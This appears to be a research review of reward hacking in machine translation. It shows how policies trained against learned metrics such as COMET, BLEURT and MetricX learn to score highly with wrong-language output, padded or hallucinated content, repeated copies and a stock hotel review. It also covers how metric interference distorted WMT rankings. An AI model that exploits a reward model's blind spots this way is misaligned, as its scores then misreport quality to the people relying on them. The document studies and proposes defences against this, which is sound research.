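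To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold reward each one reached with best-of-n sampling. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. When the researchers added noise that changed a third of the labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than √(log M). The returns to more data clearly diminish, but the exact curve is less certain.

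This theory gives an upper limit on the gain but doesn't explain why quality falls. The proofs use an ideal proxy whose score equals the expected quality of a response, given the comparisons. With such a proxy, the average reward equals the average quality under every policy, so the two can't diverge. The theory also treats responses as unrelated, whereas translations of the same sentence share words and structure. A real reward model uses these similarities to score translations that nobody has rated, and its errors grow when the similarities are misleading. In the experiments, the researchers didn't use human preferences or train a policy, but picked or reweighted responses sampled from a fixed model.

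### Do translation metrics lose accuracy on unfamiliar source texts?

There is direct evidence for translation, though much of it concerns new subject matter. For *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains*, Zouhar, Ding and colleagues (2024) collected about 25,000 MQM ratings of biomedical translations in 11 translation directions. Metrics such as COMET learn mainly from WMT ratings, and WMT's news, e-commerce, social media and conversation texts mostly share more vocabulary with one another than with biomedical text.

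The researchers measured accuracy with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when a metric and human raters order translations the same way and −1 when their orders are reversed. Because τ also depends on the mix of translations in a test set, they compared each metric with the average of three string-matching metrics, which aren't trained on ratings. Metrics trained on ratings had a much smaller advantage over this baseline on biomedical text than on WMT text, and some fell below it. BERTScore and Prism, which use pre-trained networks but no WMT ratings, didn't show the same drop in advantage.

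In further experiments, Zouhar and colleagues traced the weakness to the training on ratings. When they trained COMET's encoder further on biomedical text, BERTScore, which uses the same encoder, improved, but COMET did not. Adding biomedical ratings raised COMET's τ from 0.287 to 0.313 with 1,000 ratings and to 0.328 with 6,000, so the first thousand brought more than half of the improvement.

Even without those ratings, COMET was the most accurate metric on biomedical text, though it had lost part of its advantage over simpler metrics. The study covered only one new domain, and its comparison assumes that string-matching metrics are equally suited to both kinds of text.

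Policy training usually changes the translations but not the kind of source text. A developer who trains a policy to translate news, for example, keeps using news articles as sources. In the biomedical study, both the source text and the translations differed from the WMT data, so the study can't fully separate their effects. Raters found no errors in 72% of the biomedical segments, compared with 45% in the WMT data, and a larger share of the biomedical errors concerned fluency.

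### Do they lose accuracy on unfamiliar translations?

In *MSLC25*, Knowles, Larkin and Lo (2025) translated the same Japanese news texts from WMT 2025 into Chinese with six versions of a translation model, saved at different points in its training. The earliest version produced repetitive nonsense, and the latest produced text of middling quality. Three metrics, MetricX-25, UvA-MT and the reference-free CometKiwi, had trouble ranking the worst versions. UvA-MT scored the nonsense about as highly as WMT's strong entries.

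Knowles and colleagues warn that such errors could affect translation models trained on these metrics, particularly early in training. However, the test covered only one language pair, and the researchers ordered the six versions by BLEU and a manual check, without full human ratings. UvA-MT also scores a translation by how probable a language model finds it, so it may have failed because repetitive text is predictable, not because of gaps in any set of human ratings. Most importantly, a policy that already translates well should move away from nonsense as it improves, so developers also need to know how accurate a metric is among good translations.

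Work by Shayegh and colleagues suggests why a reward model's accuracy could fall. WMT's systems differ more in adequacy than in fluency, with an average variance between systems of 0.36 for adequacy errors and 0.12 for fluency errors. The overall human ranking agreed with the adequacy ranking on 96% of system pairs, but on only 62% when the researchers built artificial systems that differed mainly in fluency. Current metrics mostly track adequacy, so they have an advantage on WMT's usual systems. If training removes most adequacy errors, the remaining differences will be mainly in fluency, where these metrics are weaker. The reward model would then rank new versions of the translation model less accurately, even if it scored each translation's adequacy as accurately as before.

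WMT's 2025 results also show that a metric's accuracy depends on whether it is comparing whole systems or individual segments. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, report that large language models did well at ranking whole systems, while older metrics that use a reference translation did better on individual segments. Policy training depends on segment scores, because the reward determines which translations of a sentence become more probable. Ranking systems well is therefore weak evidence that a metric will make a good reward model.

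WMT closed submissions for its 2026 evaluation task on 2 August and will hold the conference on 28 and 29 October. The task includes a test of whether metrics can identify error-free translations, which should show how well they distinguish among good translations.

None of these studies follows a policy as it trains against a metric, so they don't show how much of a gap comes from selection and how much from distribution shift. Human raters could separate the two by comparing translations with the same reward. Best-of-n sampling selects by reward alone, so at any given reward its winners should be as good, on average, as other candidates from the behaviour policy. If the trained policy and the behaviour policy translate the same sentences, and raters give the trained policy lower scores among translations with a reward of 0.9, selection by reward alone can't explain the difference. It would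 mean that the trained policy had moved towards translations that the reward model overrates more. The behaviour policy may seldom earn a reward of 0.9, but drawing many candidates from it would provide enough examples.

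## Which bad translations do reward models score highly?

The calculations above used invented faults, but several teams have trained policies against real reward models and examined the results. Many of the bad translations that scored highly were in the wrong language, or added or left out content. Others were unrelated to the source.

He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, give an example from Chinese–English translation. The source is a heading about how to drink a brand of whisky:

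| Translation | Fault | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| "The rule of drinking Red Label Whisky:" | None | 2.84 |
| The same heading followed by five pieces of invented advice, such as never drinking alone | Far too long | 5.60 |
| "So trinkt man Red-Label-Whisky:" | German instead of English | 4.58 |

The reward model here was COMET-QE-DA, a version of COMET trained on direct assessment (DA) scores that rates translations without a reference translation. It gave the padded translation almost twice the reward of the correct one.

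### What happened when policies trained on these rewards

He et al. trained LLaMA-2-7B, a general language model, and NLLB-200-1.3B, a translation model for 200 languages. They first fine-tuned each model on existing translations to create separate baselines for high-resource and low-resource languages. They used 2 million examples for the high-resource languages (English paired with Chinese and German) and 200,000 for the low-resource ones (Ukrainian paired with English and Czech).

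They then trained each baseline against three reward models, for a total of 12 combinations. Besides COMET-QE-DA, they used COMET-QE-MQM, which had further training on MQM scores, and UniTE-MUP, a separate model that can also score without a reference.

The training method resembles best-of-n sampling. In each iteration, the policy produces eight translations for each of 1,024 source sentences. The developer then fine-tunes the policy on the translation that the reward model scores highest in each set of eight.

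With COMET-QE-DA, the reward rose while BLEURT fell in three of the four combinations of translation model and language group. In two of them BLEURT rose at first, so stopping early would have kept some of the improvement. In the third it fell from the start.

The largest losses came from NLLB on the low-resource languages. Its average BLEURT score fell by 18.0 points with COMET-QE-DA and by 20.0 with UniTE-MUP. These are the BLEURT scores with COMET-QE-DA, including a second run with a rule against faulty translations:

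| Direction | Baseline | Trained on the reward | Trained with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Ukrainian | 70.2 | 72.5 | 71.3 |
| Ukrainian–English | 62.7 | 33.2 | 67.0 |
| Ukrainian–Czech | 61.5 | 29.7 | 70.3 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 43.4 | 30.1 | 55.1 |
| Average | 59.4 | 41.4 | 65.9 |

Without the rule, BLEURT scores fell sharply in three translation directions and rose slightly for English–Ukrainian. No human raters scored these translations, but two other checks support the BLEURT result. The average chrF score, which measures how many character sequences a translation shares with a reference, fell from 39.5 to 20.7. The researchers also read some of the output and found severe wrong-language errors. The average COMET score still rose by 2.4 points, possibly because COMET is so similar to the reward model.

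With the same languages and reward, LLaMA's BLEURT score rose by 11.0 points. NLLB trained for twice as many iterations and at ten times the learning rate, so this doesn't prove that NLLB is more vulnerable.

### Why the faults surge late in training

He and colleagues also tracked how often the policy produced translations of the wrong length or in the wrong language. Both faults could stay rare through the early and middle iterations and then rise sharply.

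Picking the best of eight can produce this pattern. Suppose that a faulty translation always wins. If a share p of the policy's translations is faulty, the share of faulty picks is

1 − (1 − p)⁸

which is close to 8p when p is small. If one translation in 10,000 is faulty, an iteration yields on average less than one faulty pick among 1,024, which teaches the policy very little. At 1%, it yields about 79, and at 10% about 583. Each faulty pick makes the fault slightly more likely in the next iteration, so the growth feeds on itself, as in the earlier example of repeated filtering.

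A developer who reads a few dozen translations halfway through training could therefore see nothing wrong. If a fault is already common in the baseline's output, the damage can begin as soon as training does, which may be why one of the runs got worse from the start.

### A rule that rejects the obvious faults

The rule that He and colleagues added changes the reward to

r⁺(x, y) = r(x, y) − P if |y| / |x| lies outside the range [L, U] or y is in the wrong language, and r(x, y) otherwise

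where |x| and |y| are the lengths of the source and the translation, and P is a penalty. They made P infinite, so a translation that breaks the rule can't win. A language identification program checks the language.

The length limits are strict. For each language pair, the researchers set L and U to cover the most common half of the length ratios in the fine-tuning data. The rule would therefore reject about half of the translations in that data, many of them presumably acceptable. This does little harm when each sentence has eight candidates, because if each candidate had an even chance of passing, all eight would fail for only one sentence in 256.

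BLEURT rose by 6.6 points with the rule in the setting where it had fallen by 18.0. The final BLEURT score was higher with the rule than without it in 10 of the 12 combinations. The rule also slowed reward growth, and in one run the reward fell while BLEURT rose. The lost reward had presumably come from faulty translations.

The team then asked professional translators to compare the LLaMA model trained with the rule against its baseline. The translators judged the trained model's translation equal or better in 92.5% of English–Chinese cases and 87.3% of Chinese–English cases.

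"Equal or better" combines wins and ties, so a model whose translations never changed would score 100%. We can conclude only from the two percentages that the baseline won 7.5% and 12.7% of the comparisons. The 92.5% could be 7.5% wins and 85% ties, which would mean no net improvement.

Depending on the reward model, BLEURT changed by between −0.3 and +0.7 points for English–Chinese and rose by 3.3 to 3.8 points for Chinese–English. Yet the share of "equal or better" judgements was higher for English–Chinese, which suggests that many of them were ties. The translators compared no low-resource languages and no model trained without the rule, so their judgements don't test whether the rule fixed the worst case.

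The rule can't catch a hallucination, which is content with no basis in the source, if the translation has a normal length and is in the right language. For NLLB on high-resource languages with UniTE-MUP, BLEURT fell from 61.2 to 61.0 without the rule and to 60.5 with it. He et al. suspect that some other kind of fault explains these results. Language identification is also unreliable for languages with very little text available.

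### A hotel review that BLEURT scores highly against any reference

In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that even outputs unrelated to the source could score highly. They trained small translation models against six metrics in turn, using minimum risk training, which generates several candidates per sentence (here 12) and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

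Training an English–German model on BLEURT raised its BLEURT score by 15%, but its BLEU score fell to zero and its COMET score became negative. For 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, the model produced the same garbled German hotel review, which praises the hotel's location and helpful staff. It produced an almost identical text for another 386.

The human reference made little difference to the review's score. BLEURT, whose scores mostly lie between 0 and 1, gave the review 0.87 when the reference was "123", 0.90 when it was "a" and 0.83 when it was "May the sunshine always be with you."

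Training can make such a text more common only if the policy already produces something like it and the metric overrates it. Yan and colleagues found many hotel reviews in the translation model's training data, which would have made this kind of text easy to produce. They suggest that BLEURT overrates it because its own training data came from similar sources, but they didn't test this by retraining BLEURT on other data.

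If they are right about the hotel reviews, the faults that emerge depend on the policy as well as the reward model. A reward model can then pass tests on one model's translations and still overrate some of another's.

BARTScore failed in a different way. For German–English, the policy often only repeated "Mallorca!". BARTScore uses the probability that a language model assigns to a text and isn't trained on human ratings, so bad rating data can't be the cause. Yan and colleagues think metrics of this kind give high scores to text that is easy to generate, as UvA-MT may also have done.

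Training on COMET with references caused no such collapse, although BLEU fell by 15% for English–German. This differs from He and colleagues' results with reference-free COMET models. References may have helped by giving the metric a translation with the right content and language to compare against, but the two experiments also used different training methods and policies.

Yan et al. stopped the repetition by combining BLEURT with either COMET or BERTScore. The outputs were then as varied as the reference translations, with practically every sentence different. They also stabilized training by mixing in ordinary imitation of human translations. They measured the effect on quality only with automatic metrics. He et al. also tried minimum risk training but had trouble making it stable, even with their rule against length and language errors.

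### Which faults remain in newer reward models

BLEURT-20 and the COMET-QE models date from 2021 or earlier, but Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) found several of the same faults with MetricX-24, a newer and much larger network. In *Mending the Holes*, they trained LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, a language model adapted to more than 100 languages, using MetricX-24 without reference translations as the reward. The share of its translations in the wrong language rose from 7.7% to 92.4%.

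They also collected faulty translations that scored well. In one example, the task was to translate an English sentence about gymnastics into Chinese. MetricX-24 scores, with the sign reversed for use as a reward, run from −25 (worst) to 0 (best):

| Output | MetricX-24 score |
|---|---|
| A Korean translation | −2.36 |
| An English paraphrase of the source | −3.08 |
| A Chinese translation with an invented addition about athletes not having to worry about safety | −2.05 |
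| A Chinese translation followed by a second copy of itself | −2.91 |

xCOMET, a later member of the COMET family that also marks errors, gave the Korean translation 97.9 out of 100. The example doesn't include a score for a correct Chinese translation, so it shows only that the faulty ones scored near the top of the scale.

MetricX-24 can score a translation in the wrong language highly because, in this experiment, it received the source and the translation but not the language the user had asked for. A good Korean translation therefore gets the same score whether the user asked for Korean or Chinese. More human ratings can't solve this unless the input also specifies the target language.

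Metrics that receive a reference can make the same mistake. Tan and Monz tested several on the wrong-language examples in ACES. On a scale from −1 to 1, COMET-22 and an earlier 13-billion-parameter MetricX each had a score of −0.32, meaning they scored the wrong-language translation higher in roughly two thirds of cases. BLEU had a score of 0.66, because a translation in the wrong language shares few words with the reference. Tan and Monz's own model, ReMedy, had a score of 0.31 with a reference but only 0.04 without one.

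Repeating the translation exploits the newer design of MetricX-24 and xCOMET, which can score with or without a reference and receive all the texts as one continuous input. If the policy outputs its translation twice, the reward model can treat the second copy as a reference that matches the first perfectly. Liu and colleagues saw this repetition in every output of a model with 0.5 billion parameters, but not in the models with 8 billion.

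Length faults are harder to measure. After training on MetricX-24 alone, the average output shrank from 83 to 40 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the references averaged 62. The change of language may explain some of that drop, because the number of tokens needed for the same content varies by language.

To correct these faults, Liu and colleagues changed the reward to

r(x, y) = −25 if y is in the wrong language, and MetricX-24(x, y) + 20 · F(x, y) otherwise

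F measures how well the words of the source and the translation match. It combines the share of the translation's words with a counterpart in the source, which falls when the policy adds content, and the share of the source's words with a counterpart in the translation, which falls when the policy omits content.

The language check alone cut wrong-language output to 4.0%. For translation out of the main test languages, it also raised the xCOMET score from 65.7 to 70.8. But spBLEU, a version of BLEU for many languages, fell from 15.7 to 12.4. Liu and colleagues attribute this drop to added content, although the average output was slightly shorter than before training, at 79 tokens. With the word-matching term, spBLEU rose to 18.1 and xCOMET was nearly unchanged at 70.3.

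The new term let the policy earn reward by leaving words untranslated, because a source word copied into the translation matches itself. The team had to add a second program that finds and masks passages in another language before the matching score is calculated.

Native speakers compared the fully trained model's translations with those of the starting model. For Azerbaijani–Portuguese, they preferred the trained model in 42% of cases, judged the two equal in 34% and preferred the starting model in 24%. For English–Kannada, the shares were 51%, 39% and 10%. But the speakers didn't rate the model trained with only the language check, so the evidence that the word-matching term helps comes only from automatic scores.

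Using a language model as the judge doesn't remove the risk. *GRRM* (2026) reports severe failures, especially in translation out of English, in policies trained on a generative reward model, which writes its evaluation as text. The failures occurred whether or not the policy reasoned before translating, so the paper attributes them to the reward model.

Fluent translations that change the meaning remain a concern because they can pass a length and language check. *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (2026) tries to guard against them by averaging the scores of CometKiwi and LaBSE, a network that measures how similar two sentences are in meaning, including across languages. The two scores had a correlation of only 0.53 on 5,060 translations, so LaBSE adds information, but this doesn't show that it catches the unfaithful translations. LaBSE also can't replace a language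 check, because an exact copy of the source would get a perfect similarity score.

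## Can a second automatic metric reveal the gap?

Developers who train a policy on one metric usually evaluate it with another. If a policy trained on COMET also scores higher on MetricX, they take this as evidence that its translations have improved. This check works only if the two metrics don't overrate the same translations, which is doubtful when both learned from the same WMT ratings with similar networks.

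### When the check works

The second metric's score, like the reward, is the human score H plus an error, here called f. The metric measures the human gain correctly as long as the average of f stays the same, no matter how much the reward model's error e has risen.

In the earlier best-of-200 example, where quality and e varied equally, the selected translation had an average reward of 3.88 and an average quality of 1.94. Suppose that f has the same standard deviation as e, is independent of quality, and has a correlation of ρ with e. The second metric's average score for the selected translation is then 1.94 · (1 + ρ):

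| Correlation between the errors | Correlation between the two metrics | Second metric's gain | Human gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.94 | 1.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 2.91 | 1.94 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 3.69 | 1.94 |

If the second metric's errors are unrelated to the reward model's errors, the second metric shows the true gain. But if the two sets of errors have a correlation of 0.9 and half of the reward gain is error, the second metric appears to confirm almost all of the gain.

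Human ratings are needed to tell which row applies, because the correlation between the metrics can be the same whether they share errors or accuracy. For example, two metrics can have a correlation of 0.75 because they share errors, as in the second row, or because both measure quality with unrelated errors, each with a third of the variance of quality.

Two metrics are likely to share errors. If WMT's raters tended to overlook some kind of mistake, every metric trained on their ratings can learn not to penalize it. Metrics whose errors are unrelated on ordinary translations can also make the same errors on unusual ones. For instance, MetricX-24 and xCOMET both gave a high score to the Korean translation in the earlier example.

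### What happens when a metric picks the translations

In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) studied what they call metric interference, where the same metric, or a related one, is used both to improve a system and to evaluate it. Interference is direct when the metric is used to pick the output, as in MBR decoding, and indirect when it influences the model's weights, for example when it is used to select training data. They expected direct interference to distort evaluation more.

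For the direct case, they used Tower-v2-7B, a language model built for translation. It produced 20 candidates for each source text in the WMT 2023 test set, and MBR chose among them with COMET, BLEURT, chrF or BLEU. The baseline was greedy decoding, which takes the most probable next token at each step. These are the results for English–Chinese, where the effects were strongest:

| Evaluation metric | Greedy decoding | MBR with COMET | MBR with BLEURT |
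|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 87.22 | 88.38 | 87.06 |
| BLEURT | 72.89 | 72.55 | 74.33 |
| CometKiwi | 81.23 | 81.95 | 81.65 |
| xCOMET | 87.27 | 87.95 | 87.61 |
| MetricX (lower is better) | 1.40 | 1.30 | 1.29 |
| chrF | 43.23 | 39.75 | 38.91 |
| BLEU | 44.46 | 40.21 | 39.14 |

A developer who used MBR with COMET could report an improvement on CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX, or a decline on BLEURT, chrF and BLEU. Adding more metrics of the same kind wouldn't resolve the conflict. In the other three translation directions (English–German, German–English and Chinese–English), even BLEURT rose when MBR used COMET. The conclusions were similar with 50 candidates or with a model ten times larger.

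The correlations between metrics on ordinary translations would not have predicted this split. On the English–Chinese test set, COMET correlated about equally with MetricX (0.69) and chrF (0.67). Yet MetricX improved under MBR with COMET, while chrF fell by 3.5 points.

The fall in chrF doesn't prove that the translations got worse, because no one rated them. Pombal and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which raters preferred metric-based decoding output to greedy decoding output. chrF compares the output with a single reference, so it penalises a good translation that uses different words. It may therefore score the MBR output too low, just as COMET scores it too high. A drop in chrF alone also doesn't identify a specific fault, such as the wrong-language output that He and colleagues found when COMET rose and BLEURT fell.

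Language models used as judges had the same problem. For Chinese–English, MBR with Prometheus 2, an open model trained to grade text, raised the average grade Prometheus 2 gave the translations from 3.54 to 4.06. But the COMET score fell from 81.58 to 80.78, and chrF fell from 49.80 to 46.99.

### What the averages hide

To isolate the effect of interference, Pombal and colleagues compared two improvements segment by segment. The first came from replacing the 7-billion-parameter model with the 70-billion one, using greedy decoding for both, so no metric was used to choose the output. The second came from adding MBR with COMET to the smaller model.

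With the larger model, COMET and chrF changed in the same direction on more than 70% of segments. With MBR, this share fell to about 63%, and COMET rose while chrF fell on roughly a third of segments. Even on segments where chrF stayed the same, COMET rose by almost two points on average. Without interference, a COMET difference of that size would normally mean that people prefer the higher-scoring system about 95% of the time.

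When MBR used BLEURT, COMET scores again rose relative to chrF, though less than when MBR used COMET. The average COMET score for English–Chinese fell slightly, from 87.22 to 87.06, so a developer who looked only at the average would have missed the inflation.

chrF may be biased against MBR output, so part of the apparent inflation could be real improvement. Pombal and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with human scores from WMT 2024. They compared Tower-v2-70B, which had used MBR with COMET, and GPT-4, the best English–Chinese model according to the raters, with the same four other systems. For a given difference in human score, COMET favoured Tower-v2 more than it favoured GPT-4. This is better evidence of inflation, but the two models differ in much more than their decoding. A cleaner test would have people rate Tower-v2 with and without MBR.

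### Selecting training data has a weaker effect

For the indirect case, Pombal and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B, a small general language model, on 80,000 translation examples from a pool of 10 million. They chose one set at random and one each for the highest CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX scores, and the four sets barely overlapped.

For English–Chinese, each filtered model scored best on the metric used to select its data, but lexical metrics mostly rose as well. Filtering with CometKiwi improved the CometKiwi score by 5.2 points over the random sample, COMET by 2.5 and BLEU by 4.5. Since BLEU isn't trained on human ratings, its rise suggests that the data really was better.

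Self-preference was also less consistent than with MBR. For German–English and Chinese–English, the model trained on CometKiwi's selection scored best on every metric, including xCOMET and MetricX. For English–German, the model trained on xCOMET's selection scored below the random baseline on COMET, BLEU and chrF, and well below the CometKiwi-selection model on xCOMET itself.

Reinforcement learning could affect evaluation much more than data filtering does, because it applies the metric repeatedly to the policy's own output, while filtering applies it once to choose among examples that people or other systems have already produced. Pombal and colleagues leave preference training for future work and note that there aren't enough human ratings to study it.

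### A correction tested at WMT 2024

WMT 2024 showed that interference can affect a published ranking. Tower-v2 used MBR decoding with COMET to choose its translations. Automatic metrics ranked it first for every language pair, but human raters did not. The organisers had followed the usual advice to evaluate with a different metric, averaging the scores of MetricX and a large version of CometKiwi.

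Pombal and colleagues, several of whom had helped build Tower-v2, propose a correction called MintAdjust. It works in three steps:

1. Take translations from a system whose output no metric selected, and score each one with COMET and with several other metrics.
2. Train a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict the COMET score from the other scores.
3. Score the affected system's translations with the other metrics, and replace their COMET scores with the predictions.

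Suppose a translation has a COMET score of 90, but ordinary translations with similar scores on the other metrics average 86 on COMET. The corrected score would be about 86. The method needs no human ratings, but related metrics are inflated too, so the corrected score can still be too high. The method combines several metrics in the hope of diluting their separate biases.

They tested MintAdjust on the 11 language pairs that people rated at WMT 2024, using only comparisons between Tower-v2 and another system. For each comparison, agreement with the raters is

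1 − |p_h − p_m|

where p_h is the p-value for the hypothesis that people prefer one system to the other, and p_m is the corresponding p-value for the metric. This rewards a metric for ranking the pair correctly and for being about as certain as the human data allows. If p_h is 0.02, a metric with a p-value of 0.02 gets 1, and one that is just as confident of the opposite ranking gets 0.04.

| Metric | All comparisons with Tower-v2 | Comparisons with strong systems |
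|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.5958 | 0.4556 |
| xCOMET | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| COMET, uncorrected | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| COMET, corrected | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

Across all comparisons, the correction raised agreement by only 0.0001, because a loss of 0.098 for English–Ukrainian almost exactly cancelled a gain of 0.055 for English–Japanese and smaller gains elsewhere. Against the strong systems (GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro), agreement rose by 0.0071. About 60% of that came from Japanese–Chinese, where agreement was only 0.27 even after the correction. With at most three comparisons per language pair and no reported margin of error, such a small difference could be chance.

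Other versions did better, and agreement across all comparisons reached 0.8656 when the random forest used only reference-based metrics and was trained on the output of all the other systems. But the researchers found this version by trying many combinations on the same human ratings, so it needs testing on another year's systems.

Although COMET was used to choose Tower-v2's translations, uncorrected COMET did at least as well as xCOMET and MetricX in both columns, so switching to either would not have made the ranking more accurate. chrF, the metric least like COMET, did much worse. A second metric needs to be both accurate and independent of the first, and none of the alternatives tested here clearly was.

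### Automatic and human rankings at WMT 2025

The following year, WMT's organisers broadened their automatic score, AutoRank. According to *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, it combined three trained metrics (MetricX-24, xCOMET and CometKiwi) with two language models, GPT-4.1 and Command A, that rated translations using a prompt called GEMBA-ESA. For Bhojpuri and Maasai, where these metrics haven't been shown to be reliable, the organisers used only chrF++, a variant of chrF that also counts words.

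In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) later compared the results with human ratings for 16 language pairs. AutoRank had put Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter translation model, first for every pair except English–Bhojpuri. Raters placed Gemini 2.5 Pro in the top group for 14 of the 16 pairs.

The table shows where the two systems placed for seven of the pairs. A range means raters' scores didn't clearly separate the system from its neighbours. The human ranking also includes the human reference translation.

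| Language pair | Shy-hunyuan-MT, AutoRank | Shy-hunyuan-MT, raters | Gemini 2.5 Pro, AutoRank | Gemini 2.5 Pro, raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 1 | 11–16 | 8 | 4 |
| English–Japanese | 1 | 8–12 | 3 | 2–4 |
| English–Icelandic | 1 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Czech–German | 1 | 4–7 | 4 | 1 |
| English–Russian | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| English–Italian | 1 | 1–4 | 3 | 1–4 |
| English–Chinese | 1 | 2–4 | 2–3 | 6–11 |

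AutoRank put Shy-hunyuan-MT first in 15 language pairs, but raters gave Gemini the higher average score in 13 of them, all except English–Chinese and English–Korean. Raters still ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT best in ten language pairs among the constrained entries, which had to use open models of at most 20 billion parameters.

AutoRank also overstated Shy-hunyuan-MT's lead. It gives the best system a score of 1 and the worst a score equal to the number of systems. For English–Chinese, Shy-hunyuan-MT scored 1.0 and the next eight systems scored between 4.0 and 5.0. Human raters gave Shy-hunyuan-MT 88.2 out of 100 and the other eight between 79.0 and 88.4, with Algharb the highest.

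According to the organisers, Shy-hunyuan-MT's developers trained it with GRPO, an online reinforcement learning algorithm, using two metrics as rewards: a larger version of xCOMET, and GEMBA with the model DeepSeek V3. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that this training may explain the discrepancy. That is plausible because AutoRank included metrics closely related to both rewards, but there is no version of the system without this training to compare it with.

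The separate scores for English–Czech show where the disagreement came from:

| Scorer | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| xCOMET | 0.639 | 0.574 |
| CometKiwi | 0.658 | 0.633 |
| MetricX-24 (closer to 0 is better) | −5.5 | −6.2 |
| GEMBA-ESA with GPT-4.1 | 89.4 | 91.5 |
| GEMBA-ESA with Command A | 83.7 | 83.8 |
| Human raters | 87.1 | 88.7 |

All three trained metrics favoured Shy-hunyuan-MT, including CometKiwi and MetricX-24, which the organisers don't list among its rewards. Only the language models ranked the two systems in the same order as the human raters, and Command A's scores for the two were nearly equal. Averaging the five scores hid this disagreement, which could have given the organisers reason to doubt Shy-hunyuan-MT's lead.

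GPT-4.1 was also the better predictor of human ratings for English–Egyptian Arabic. Excluding the human translation, the five systems it scored highest were the five that raters scored highest, although one of them was GPT-4.1 itself. But its scores poorly reflected how far apart raters placed the systems. It gave Shy-hunyuan-MT 75.0 and DeepSeek V3 75.7, while raters gave them 3.2 and 56.8.

The Egyptian Arabic results don't clearly show metric interference. Systems often produced Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect, and metrics that don't take the target language as input would probably miss this, so they could overrate such output from any system, however it was trained. The Maasai results don't clearly show interference either. chrF++ ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT first and raters placed it sixth, but the organisers don't mention chrF++ as a reward, and even the human translation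 scored below 10 out of 100.

CommandA-WMT, an adapted version of Command A, allows a comparison closer to a before-and-after test because raters scored both models for eight language pairs. The organisers list preference tuning and MBR among the adaptation methods but don't name a metric. AutoRank improved for all eight pairs, but the human score improved for only six. It fell from 86.8 to 85.6 for Czech–German and from 74.0 to 34.6 for English–Egyptian Arabic. The human score rose for Czech–Ukrainian, but raters still scored CommandA-WMT 3.4 points lower than GPT-4.1, which had the same AutoRank score.

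Human rankings also contain errors. The correlation between two raters' scores for the same translations averaged only 0.28 for English–Japanese and 0.23 for English–Chinese, so a difference of one or two places in the rankings for those language pairs means little. When a researcher re-rated part of the English–Serbian output, Gemini again scored clearly above the human translation, and Shy-hunyuan-MT and GPT-4.1 scored close to it.

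### What changes at WMT 2026

In 2025, AutoRank also determined which systems people rated, usually about 18 per language pair. The rest kept their automatic ranking as the official result. A good system that the metrics underrated could therefore have received no human evaluation.

WMT (2026) planned to have people rate every 2026 submission except obviously broken ones, and to publish no preliminary automatic results. Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists the paper on the human evaluation in the conference programme. To compare the human ranking with an automatic one, someone will have to score the translations with metrics separately. That comparison could include low-scoring systems, which the 2025 human ratings left out.

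## When have human raters confirmed a reward gain, and how many ratings does it take to know?

In several experiments, raters preferred translations that were selected with a reward model or came from a system trained with one. The clearest result came from a system that picked the best of 1,024 Japanese translations. In other experiments, raters saw no improvement or gave lower scores to a policy with a higher reward. Most of these checks covered 50 to 500 sentences, which is often too few to measure the small gains from training.

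### The record of human checks

In 2016, Google trained an English–French system with a single-sentence variant of BLEU as the reward. *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (Shu, Yoo and Ha, 2021) used BLEURT instead. *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* (Ramos, Almeida and colleagues) compared three ways of training on xCOMET. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (Tan, Mitani and colleagues, 2025) left the model unchanged and used CometKiwi to choose among its translations. Google's *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes open models trained on MetricX and several other rewards.

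| Experiment | Training or selection target | Reward gain | Human result | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's 2016 system | BLEU variant | +0.81 BLEU | −0.02 on a scale from 0 to 6 | 500 sentences |
| Shu and colleagues | BLEURT | +0.03 to +0.07 BLEURT | Coverage better in 23% of cases, worse in 17% | Up to 150 sentences, three crowd workers each |
| Ramos and colleagues, one reward per sentence | xCOMET | +0.58 out of 100 | +2.85 out of 100 | 200 sentences, two translators |
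| The same team, one reward per token | xCOMET error marks | +1.21 | +2.15 | The same 200 |
| The same team, preference training | xCOMET | +0.34 | −3.00 | The same 200 |
| Tan and colleagues, best of 1,024 | CometKiwi | Positive by construction | +5.2 to +22.8 out of 100 | 50 segments per model, four raters |
| Google, TranslateGemma 27B | MetricX and four other rewards | MetricX error score down from 4.04 to 3.09 | Better in 7 of 10 language pairs, worse in 3 | 10 language pairs |

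Human raters in ReST preferred every trained policy to its baseline. Native speakers favoured Liu and colleagues' trained model in both language pairs they judged.

### Why BLEU was a poor guide in both early experiments

Google's raters scored four translations of each sentence side by side. The older phrase-based system averaged 3.87, the neural system 4.46 before reinforcement learning and 4.44 after it, and the human translation 4.82. The raters could clearly tell good systems from weaker ones, but they saw no benefit from reinforcement learning. Google concluded that reinforcement learning might be improving only BLEU and did not use it in later tests on production data.

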